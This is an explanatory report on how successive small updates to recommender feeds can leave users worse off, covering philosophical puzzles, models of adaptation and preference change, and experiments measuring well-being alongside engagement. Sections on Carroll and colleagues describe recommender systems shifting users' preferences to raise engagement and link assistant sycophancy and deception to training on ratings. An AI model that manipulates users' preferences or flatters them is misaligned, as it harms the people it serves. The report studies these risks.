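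A stronger argument is that some step must be noticeably worse. The man would give up $10 million to escape setting 1000, so the harm from the pain is worth at least that much to him. If the harm builds up over 1,000 steps, it averages at least $10,000 a step, and at least one step must do as much harm as the money he is paid for it can offset. He may even be able to find such a step. Settings 500 and 501 feel the same when he compares them directly, but perhaps he can tell 501 from 480 but not 500 from 480. On this view, his error is to treat a difference that he cannot feel directly as no difference at all. White notes that anyone who accepts this argument must deny that the man may always take the higher of two neighbouring settings for the money, even in a one-off choice. White himself is persuaded that Quinn's case is a real counterexample to the standard theory.

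The disagreement affects what an operator would have to measure. If the critics are right, every decline includes some updates that make users worse off, and a large enough experiment on single updates would find them. If Quinn is right, users can truly prefer each version to the last throughout a decline, and then no test of neighbouring versions would reveal it, however many people took part. Comparing V₂₀ with V₀ would reveal either kind of decline.

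### The tyranny of small decisions

Small choices can add up to a bad result even without a cycle, if nobody gets to choose the total. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Ithaca, in New York State, had a passenger railway that ran in all weathers. Many travellers took the bus or the plane in good weather and relied on the train in bad weather. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the service. Travellers had decided one trip at a time, assuming the train would still be there for the next one, but together their decisions determined whether the service would survive.

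Kahn proposed that residents test whether the closure was a mistake by asking themselves how much they would have pledged each year to keep the service. If that is more than they spent on tickets, the market did not reflect the railway's full value to them. Kahn was confident that they would have pledged more, but his evidence was introspection. The ecologist William Odum later applied Kahn's argument about small decisions to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions about small plots.

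A feed can lose features in this way. Suppose it offers a chronological timeline that most people open only when something important is happening. On an ordinary evening they choose the ranked feed, and each of these evenings counts in the usage figures as evidence that few people want the chronological one. The operator removes it, although many users would have paid a little to keep it. Their choices accurately showed which feed they wanted each evening, but nobody had asked whether they wanted the chronological timeline to remain available.

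People also have good reasons not to examine small changes. In the law review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose. One of several mechanisms he lists is small change tolerance. In his example, people who would oppose gun confiscation may ignore a registration law because they are too busy for little things, and a series of such laws may add up to something close to confiscation. He also discusses people's wish not to seem extreme or petty.

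Some invented numbers show why ignoring small changes can be sensible. Suppose each of the feed's twenty updates causes a user three minutes of irritation a year, and reading the notice about it takes five minutes. Over one year, none of these notices is worth reading. Together, though, the updates add up to an hour of irritation a year, so a single notice describing the whole difference between January and December would be well worth five minutes. In this example, users fail to object because each notice tells them too little to be worth the time it takes to read.

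### Getting used to each change

In practice, people adapt to changes, whereas the people in the examples so far react to the tenth step just as they did to the first. Aperjis and Huberman (2010), in *Social Attention and The Provider's Dilemma*, model a website whose provider wants to earn more by imposing an inconvenience on users, such as adverts or a fee. Users start with a positive level of utility, u₀. Each increase in inconvenience immediately lowers their utility by a partly random amount, and a user whose utility falls below zero leaves. In the simplest version, those who stay adapt completely within one period, so their utility returns to u₀ before the next increase.

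Let p(x) be the probability that a user stays after inconvenience rises by x. If the site wants a total increase of A and introduces it in equal steps of size x, it takes A/x steps, and the share of users left at the end is

s = p(x)^(A/x)

Whether small steps keep more users depends on the shape of p. Aperjis and Huberman's two example curves are exp(−x²) and exp(−√x). For a total increase of 2, they give:

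| Number of steps | Users left if p(x) = exp(−x²) | Users left if p(x) = exp(−√x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 45% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2% |

With the first curve, people hardly mind a small change but will not put up with a large one. An increase of 0.2 loses only about 4% of them. With the second, much of the loss comes from making any change at all. An increase of 0.2 loses 36%, while a single increase ten times as large loses 76%, so the site keeps more users by making the whole increase at once. In general, more steps keep more users if the logarithm of p is concave, and fewer steps do if it is convex. In the borderline case, exp(−x), about 14% remain however the site divides the increase.

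Aperjis and Huberman also consider sites where any change, however slight, makes some users leave. Suppose each change drives away 3% of users, on top of the losses from the first curve. Splitting the increase then helps only up to a point. About 50% of users remain if it is split into eleven or twelve steps, but only 20% if it is split into fifty. So an operator cannot always get users to accept a change by moving slowly enough. Aperjis and Huberman suggest that a site could measure its own curve with A/B tests.

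Gradual change can also affect how far an operator goes. Suppose revenue per user is proportional to the total inconvenience, the first curve applies, and the operator doesn't mind waiting. The operator earns most with a total increase of about 0.71 if it has to impose everything in one step, and about 2.24 if it can use ten. In both cases 61% of users stay, so retention figures would not show that the gradual operator had imposed about three times as much inconvenience.

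Whether these remaining users are worse off depends partly on the account of welfare. In the model, utility is felt experience, and it returns to u₀ after every step. On this account, if users adapt completely, those who stay are worse off only during each temporary dip. Small steps may even be better for users, because under the first curve they keep many people from being driven off a site they liked. On the other accounts, the loss can last. If the adverts take ten minutes a day, users lose about 60 hours a year that they could have spent with friends or asleep, whether or not the adverts still annoy them. If asked, they might also say that they would happily pay to get the time back.

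Even in terms of felt experience, "adaptation" can mean that a loss has gone or that people have stopped noticing it. Aperjis and Huberman describe people who become less aware of past changes, and they cite evidence that people may not detect a very slow change. Someone who no longer notices the adverts may have stopped suffering from them, or may be a little more irritable every evening without knowing why. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from records of who stays. A quick trial of the old version wouldn't help either, because even a fully adapted user would probably enjoy the sudden absence of adverts for a while. That pleasure should fade if adaptation has removed the loss, leaving them no happier than users who still see adverts, but the difference should last if adaptation has only hidden the loss. The comparison therefore has to run long enough for people to get used to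 both versions, which is one use of holdout groups.

Aperjis and Huberman also allow for incomplete adaptation, in which utility recovers only to some level below u₀. Each further increase then starts from a lower point, so users are more likely to leave than the simple formula predicts.

### Steps that change what a person wants

The self-torturer badly wants to go back when he reaches setting 1000, but the blogger Scott Alexander describes someone who would not. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. This seems a good bargain, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. After some thought, he decides he can safely take five of these pills.

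But the person who decides about the sixth pill is 95% Gandhi, who cares slightly less about pacifism. He is also comfortable with losing another five points, and so is the 90% Gandhi who follows him. If every later version reasons the same way, he ends up as a willing murderer with a fortune. No version thought his own choice was a mistake, and the last one has no regrets.

This makes the case harder to detect than Quinn's. If an operator offered its users the January version again in December, people in the self-torturer's position would take it, but people in Gandhi's position would turn it down. The operator could then truthfully report that its users preferred the current product. Their refusal would be weak evidence that the year had gone well, because the updates had helped to form the preferences that led them to refuse.

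Alexander's remedy is precommitment. Gandhi could swear to stop after five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. It helps if the limit is a Schelling point, a place on the slope that stands out from its neighbours. Alexander gives the example of a man who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight he would rather play for ten more minutes, but he can see that 12:10 is no more special than 12:20, and that if he plays past midnight he will probably play all night.

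To precommit, a person needs to see the slope in advance. Gandhi knows what each pill does and how many are on offer. A user who joins a feed doesn't know what each change will do or how many there will be, so they would have to set a limit on something observable, such as minutes a day. The oath also lets the original Gandhi overrule the later, 95% Gandhi, which seems right because we share his horror of murder. If the pills had slowly cured him of a prejudice, we would want the later self to be free to break the oath.

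Volokh's definition excludes this problem because it covers only decisions by other people. He mentions the fear that supporting one measure will lead a person to support another that they now oppose, but sets it aside as outside his subject. That change in a person's own views is the central problem for systems that learn from their users.

### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. The usual model of an AI system that acts over time has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function becomes R_θ, so the same event can score differently for the same person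 at different times. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state of mind he scores the conspiracy content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, a recommender that keeps showing him this content gets −100, then +100, then +100 again, so the total of his scores becomes positive at the third step. A system that maximises this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, against his original wishes. No action is best by both his original standards and his new ones, and they call such situations normatively ambiguous.

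They prove a more general version for a person with only two possible states of mind, where the move from the first to the second is irreversible. If the person's average approval after the move can be higher than the best average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the move. This holds whether or not the change is good for the person.

One might hope to avoid this by defining the system's goal more carefully. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it could mean for a system to be aligned with a person whose preferences change:

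| Definition | Which preferences count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to convert Bob |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | It can lock people into old views, or make them miserable in pursuit of old goals |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | It gives up improvements on that path and can still allow bad influence |
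| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, with no regard for later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
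| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Often only inaction passes |

Carroll and colleagues argue that two of these definitions resemble current practice. Recommenders that learn to maximise engagement over the long term come close to the real-time definition, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Standard training of assistants on human ratings resembles the final definition, because people judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and deception by assistants can be understood this way, but they stress that the definitions match real training methods only approximately.

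The initial definition can go badly wrong, although it seems the safest because a system that ignores later preferences has no obvious reason to influence them. In a second example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a user named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will still encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system using this definition will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind.

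Carroll and colleagues propose their own test, ParetoUD. A policy passes if each of the person's possible selves likes it at least as much as inaction, and if no other policy that meets this first condition is better for one self without being worse for another. The test protects all of Bob's possible selves, but they disagree completely, so the system must leave him alone. The first condition is also weak against a feed that declines slowly, because it compares the feed with having no feed. A later version could meet it while being far worse than January's.

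Carroll and colleagues invented these small cases to show that each definition can fail, so the cases do not prove that systems with such goals usually cause harm. More troubling, the mathematics does not determine what counts as failure. If Bob's story were about a man who dreads therapy but is glad of it once it has changed him, the numbers could be the same, and many people would want the system to go ahead. Distinguishing the two stories requires a judgment about whether the change in Bob is legitimate.

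### Limits on influence, and where to measure from

Since nobody has found the right goal, some researchers propose limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest a trust region, a set of preference shifts that the designers consider safe. Before anyone uses a new recommender, the operator trains a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under it, then checks how far these predictions depart from the safe shifts.

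They measure the departure by comparing how much users would value the recommended items with the preferences they would have under the new recommender and with the safe preferences. Suppose a clip is worth 8 to a user whose tastes the recommender has shaped, but would be worth 3 to the same user with safe preferences. The difference of 5 counts against the recommender. If the clip were worth 8 either way, there would be no penalty, even if the user's tastes had changed in other respects.

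In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that planned for long-term engagement pushed artificial users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next click had the same effect, but less strongly. The long-term planner scored 35% worse on the safety measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for unsafe shifts. The penalised recommender still produced engagement. Carroll and colleagues warn that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since nobody can observe preferences directly.

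Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a similar limit that they call bounded influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and write Δ(t) for the distance between the two at time t. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for cumulative influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but in the formula it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any one time. This makes it more useful for catching a slow decline. Suppose a feed moves a user's preferences 0.01 further from the baseline every week. A limit of 0.02 on weekly change would never stop it. With δ = 0.1, the feed exceeds the limit in week 11, when the distance reaches 0.11. With B = 1, it exceeds the budget in week 14.

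The formula compares only expected preferences, so it can miss large shifts. If a system is equally likely to push a person strongly in one direction or the opposite one, the expected preference may not move, and neither limit applies. An operator would also have to look at the range of possible shifts.

All such limits depend on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) consider using a person's initial preferences as the baseline, but admit that this is crude, since people change their minds all the time without being manipulated. Their main candidate is how preferences would develop without a recommender, which they approximate with a feed of random items. In their simulation, preferences drifted under the random feed too, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders' push. A real feed of random posts would also be strange and have its own effects, so it is unclear how well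 it represents life without the product.

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational system, they suggest comparing it with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction or violence. A limit on influence would then leave the harm in place. Someone would have to decide which changes are improvements, and the limit was meant to avoid that judgment.

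The most convenient baseline for an operator is the previous release, but using it would renew the allowance with every update. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes less relevant over time as people change for unrelated reasons. An operator could keep a fixed baseline and publish its reasons whenever it adopts a new one, so that someone would at least have to defend the change.

### The case for small steps

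None of this shows that large changes are better. A mistake in a small change usually does little damage, and the operator can learn from it before making the next. If the operator releases twenty changes at once and well-being falls, it cannot tell which ones were responsible. Volokh takes slippery slopes seriously but says that objections based on them can't always be decisive. For example, creating a police force has been the first step toward a police state in some places, but societies still need police.

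Refusing to change has costs as well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adjust to a changing environment while their AI assistants pull them back towards a picture of what they used to value. Leaving out random variation and differences between users, their equations imply that values settle at a distance behind the environment of

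v(1 + α/λ) / w

Here v is how fast the environment moves, w is how strongly people learn from it, α is how strongly the assistant pulls on them, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, people without an assistant trail the environment by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 increases this lag to 0.5, while one that updates ten times as fast increases it only to 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. Their model assumes that people do better when their values fit their surroundings, so it cannot establish that keeping up is always good. But it does illustrate that an assistant that keeps acting on a user's old preferences also influences the user.

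The defence of small steps relies on being able to go back, which Quinn's device doesn't allow. Even if it did, how far the man could go back at once would matter. At 1000, moving down one setting would cost him $10,000 and bring no relief he could feel, so he would refuse. He would have the same reason to refuse at 999. Only an offer to go down several hundred settings at once would tempt him. Similarly, a button that undoes the latest update may be of little use to someone who objects to the last twenty. An operator that wants its changes to be reversible has to keep a much older version working.

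The effects of small steps are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations by the usual statistical standard, an experiment needs about 157,000 people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, the total of twenty such steps, it needs about 390. Large platforms have enough users for the bigger test but may find it difficult to survey so many of them about their lives. Small releases help an operator find the cause of a problem, but the operator also has reason to make comparisons over a long series of releases, where a problem is easier to detect.

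When the steps change what people want, neither the option to reverse them nor more data is enough. After a hundred pills, Gandhi would refuse an antidote and say in a survey that he was satisfied. An operator could ask users in January what they hope the feed will do for them, then show them their answers in December. Some would say they had since learned better, and they might be right. Seeing their old answers would give them a reason to think about how their wants had changed, which comparing the latest update with the one before would not.

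## Experiments that measured users' well-being alongside engagement

Several experiments have measured both how much people used a platform and how they felt or what they wanted. Most compared having access to a platform with not having it. Fewer changed only the ranking of content, although that is the change an operator usually makes.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomised 2,897 Facebook users and paid one group $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than the control group, but they also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They continued to use Facebook less than the control group after the payments ended.

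Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report two much larger trials from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The trials included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the trials measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants rated how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

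Leaving Facebook improved the combined index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. An effect of 0.060 would move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Facebook result is statistically secure. The Instagram result is significant at the usual 5% level on its own (p = 0.016), but after the team adjusted for the project's 61 outcomes, it missed the threshold they had set in advance.

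Seven earlier trials in which people abstained for at least a week, including the 2020 one, have a weighted average effect of 0.11. Their estimates range from 0.02, in a trial of 151 people, to 0.47, in a trial of 140. With samples that small, much of the spread is probably due to chance, and the two large trials are a better guide to the effect's size.

During the five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on any given day. An operator would count that as success, but similar people who were paid to stay away felt slightly better. If welfare means how people feel, heavy use was a poor sign that the platform was improving their lives. The result is less clear if welfare means getting what people prefer, because the participants wanted money to leave.

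The participants were also unusual. Allcott and colleagues sent 10.6 million Facebook invitations, and fewer than 1% of those invited finished the study. They excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, which removed the users who valued the platform most. Participants knew the experiment was about leaving, which may have influenced their answers, although the control group's week away should have reduced this problem.

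### What leaving can show about ranking

A deactivation trial compares a platform with whatever people do instead. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for more than a quarter of their participants. Leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram cut Instagram use by 20 minutes a day and had no detectable effect on total app use, so the Instagram estimate mainly compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. If those apps had been more depressing, Instagram might have appeared to be good for people.

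Deactivation also removes everything on the platform, including the ranking, the adverts and the posts from friends. The effect of removing all of it doesn't show whether the latest update to the feed made users better or worse off. Neither trial compared two versions of the ranking, so an operator can't use either trial to decide which version to keep.

Assigning people directly to the two rankings is far more efficient than running a deactivation trial under each and seeing whether leaving helps more under one of them. Judging by the precision of the Facebook trial's estimate, two trials of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.06 standard deviations, which is as large as the entire effect of leaving Facebook.

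Deactivation might also help less in a quieter month, since people in the control groups felt worse around the election than before or after it. Allcott and colleagues found no significantly larger effect among politically engaged users, who might be expected to benefit more if political content were responsible, but this is only indirect evidence about other times of year.

### Use that people would rather cut

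In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether habit and weak self-control keep people from leaving, even if leaving would make them feel better. Their study included about 2,000 American smartphone users.

Researchers paid one group to cut down for three weeks on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsing. Use fell by 39%, and it stayed below the control group's level after the payments stopped. This suggests habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more later. Another group was not paid to cut down but could set daily limits on their own future use. Their use fell by about 16%, although people who always did what they planned would have no need for such limits.

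Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model to these responses and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model leaves out people who misjudge their own use.

The estimate that weak self-control explains 31% of use comes from a model that treats the plans people make in advance as what they really want. That is usually sensible, but someone who stays up late talking to an old friend may be right to break a plan. An A/B test that counts minutes doesn't distinguish use caused by weak self-control from the other 69%, and an update could increase either.

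### A platform that its users would pay to close

Weak self-control isn't the only possible reason why people keep using something that they wish did not exist. They may also stay because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students who answered questions about TikTok or Instagram with real money at stake. The experiment had three steps:

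- Students stated how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everybody else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
- They stated their price again on the assumption that all participating students at their university were also being paid to leave. It fell to $40 and $36, because a platform is worth less when fewer friends use it.
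- They stated whether they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participating students to be deactivated, including themselves. On average, users would pay $28 to have this happen for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

The last two answers measure different things. In the second step, the others are leaving anyway and a student decides only about their own account. In the third, the student decides whether the platform continues for the whole group.

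The averages for Instagram show how this can trap people. If a student values having no one on the platform at zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$10. Being the only one to leave is worth $47 less, or −$57, because the student misses out on what the others are doing. So each student stays, although on average they would prefer that nobody had it. Students without an account would pay $39 to have the others deactivated, which also suggests that other people's use makes those who stay out worse off.

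The two-system model cannot produce this trap, because in that model the value of staying off the platform is fixed. In the students' case, the platform has made staying off it worse. An update could do the same, for instance by moving party invitations into the app. Use would rise, and people could be worse off on average even though everyone was acting sensibly.

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students the same questions about navigation apps, the students on average placed a large positive value on keeping them, which suggests that the earlier answers weren't just dislike of technology companies. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Students gave the Instagram version about a 45% chance, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so doubt that it would happen doesn't seem to explain the negative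 values. The published version, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), reports the same pattern, with a positive value when others stay and a negative one when the whole group leaves.

The students were young, and their friends probably used the same platforms, which would make the trap stronger. It is unclear whether a 50-year-old who uses Facebook for a gardening group is in a similar position. The result also depends on money valuations, which have their own problems.

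### Ranking by what people say they want

Other researchers have left people on the platform and changed what they see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they collected tweets from both feeds for about 800 users, who rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see it.

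Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. Across all tweets, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Lerman summarises research of this kind as showing that optimising for engagement can reduce user satisfaction, but on Twitter this was true only of political content, not of the feed as a whole.

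Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, since people tended to want posts from their own side. Users rated single tweets, and nobody used this third feed for any length of time, so the results don't show how any of the feeds would affect a person's life.

*Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared two recommenders in a randomised experiment with 6,488 people. One learned what each person actually wanted, and the other learned what the person ideally wanted. The "ideal" recommender got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users were more likely to feel better off and to say their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and said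 they were more likely to use it again.

An operator judging this experiment by clicks would have kept the version that was worse by users' own account. If users of the better version did return more often, as they said they intended to, that version might have led to more engagement in the long run. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it was short and recorded only intentions to return. People who have just answered questions about their ideals may also feel some pressure to approve of recommendations based on them.

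### Feed trials on live platforms

Trials on real platforms have mostly measured political attitudes. Before the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms but were no less polarised. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down the feed on X for ten days, which reduced polarisation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement and no effect on hostility between parties.

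Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) also measured well-being in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their sample was 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit whose browsers ran an extension that could rearrange their feeds. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 2,729 of them kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five new rankers, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. All five were meant to improve political life, for example by promoting posts that people in both parties would value.

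The well-being index asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life. A separate experience index asked about the platforms: whether users had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. The changes for each ranker, compared with the normal ranking, were:

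| Ranker | What it did | Minutes a day on X | Likes, shares and other actions a day, all platforms | Experience index (SD) | Well-being index (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised constructive posts | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | +0.48* | +0.19 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones | +0.36* | +0.64* | −0.064* | +0.013 |
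| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should like | −0.51* | −0.55* | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | +0.19 | −0.08 | −0.068* | −0.016 |

An asterisk marks a result with p below 0.05, and SD means standard deviations.

The Challenging Stereotypes ranker comes closest to a case where a metric improves while users' experience gets worse. Its users took about 11% more actions and spent about 12% more time on X, but they reported worse experiences. On Facebook, however, the ranker reduced time spent by 0.46 minutes a day. The experience index combines answers about all three platforms, so it is unclear whether experiences got worse on X.

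A lower experience score may not mean a worse life, either. Someone who sees more news will probably see more that is "bad for the world" without being harmed by it. Add News lowered the experience index but also reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations. Judged by a list of objective goods, its users might have been better off, though their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

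Engagement and users' experience didn't always move in opposite directions. With Diverse Approval, use fell and experience hardly changed. With the ranker that lowered insults and outrage, time on X rose by about 16%, hostility between parties fell by 0.042 standard deviations, and experience showed no clear change. An operator of X that rejected this ranker because it was designed for civic ends would have missed the increase in time spent as well as the reduction in hostility.

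Stray and colleagues also give figures for all the rankers combined: 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit. These are almost identical to their figures for the two bridging rankers alone. Averaging the five separate estimates, weighted by group size, gives about 0.13 more on X, 0.29 fewer on Facebook and 0.11 fewer on Reddit. The combined figures may therefore leave out three of the rankers, so the separate estimates are safer to use.

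Across all five rankers, the average effect on well-being was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. An effect as large as that of leaving Facebook is therefore unlikely, although the two studies asked different questions about mood. The result is weaker evidence on whether ranking matters, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, kept the normal ranking. Changing part of what someone sees in eight minutes a day is unlikely to affect how rested they feel in the morning.

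Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar for the new rankers and the normal one, so dropout probably did not bias the comparison much. However, those who stayed may tolerate a changed feed better than most users.

### Users hidden by the average

An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone improved by 0.06, or that 20% of people improved by 0.6, 15% got worse by 0.4 and the rest didn't change. A randomised trial estimates the average equally well in both cases but can't easily distinguish them, because each person either leaves or stays, and nobody observes how they would have felt otherwise.

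Researchers can compare groups instead. In the Instagram trial, Allcott and colleagues found an improvement of 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24. Their estimates for the other age and sex groups were less than half as large, and the true effects could have been zero. In the Facebook trial, people over 35 improved more than younger people. The team had not planned these analyses in advance, and when researchers compare enough groups, some differences will appear by chance. Group comparisons also reveal only differences linked to characteristics the researchers recorded. A comparison by age and sex would not show whether leaving Facebook harms people who have just moved to a new town.

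An average effect near zero can also hide differences between groups. In the five-ranker trial, the combined effect on news knowledge was close to zero, but it was −0.147 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats and about +0.05 among Democrats. The fall in the experience index was concentrated among Democrats, who made up most of the sample. Stray and colleagues checked several such splits on eight outcomes, so any single difference needs to be replicated before an operator relies on it.

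Li and colleagues cite research that followed adolescents over time and found that social media use was associated with better momentary mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest. This research comes closer to measuring effects on individuals, but it is correlational, so a teenager's low mood may be a cause of scrolling or a result of it. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

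Money valuations avoid part of the difficulty because each person states their own. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. The average Instagram user would have paid to close the platform, but around half of its users did not value it negatively. A student who runs a small business through Instagram and one who feels obliged to check it every hour may both open it daily. Closing it would harm the first student and help the second, while a new ranking or an optional time limit might help the second with little harm to the first.

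## Long-running experiments on accumulated product changes

The deactivation and ranking trials each tested a single change over weeks or months, but users of a real product experience a long series of changes. To learn whether changes that passed short tests have added up to something people dislike, an operator has to know what short tests miss and compare today's product with a much older one.

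### What a two-week test can miss

A two-week test records only the first reaction to a product change. People rarely close an account on the day an update annoys them. They may open the app a little less each month, or put off leaving until a friend suggests an alternative. Other reactions fade, as when people click a new button because it is new and stop once they know what it does.

Users who leave can also distort the averages. Suppose each group in a test has 1,000 people who use a feed for an average of 40 minutes a day. An update drives away 100 lighter users, who averaged 20 minutes, and changes nothing for the rest. Average time per active user rises to about 42 minutes, although total time has fallen by 5%. Dividing total time by everyone assigned to the group corrects this average, but a satisfaction survey can't be corrected the same way because the people who left aren't there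 to answer it.

Even a test that counts departures properly can mislead, as Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows with a simple model. New users join a service at a constant rate, and existing users are more likely to leave if its recommendations suit them badly. "Quality" here could be the share of recommended items that people click. In one example, an update lowers quality from 0.75 to about 0.70 for users whom the service already suited, and raises it from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the others. Ma's equations then give:

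| | Before the update | During a short test | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |

Badly served users come and go quickly, so their numbers soon rise to a new level after the update. Well-served users tend to stay for a long time, so their numbers take many periods to fall. A short test therefore shows the gain before the loss appears. Ma has no data and chose the values to make this reversal possible, so the model cannot show how common such reversals are. A smaller user base also doesn't necessarily mean lower welfare, since the update improved the service for users who had been badly served.

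The recommender may keep changing after a test ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to sleep. For randomly chosen users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

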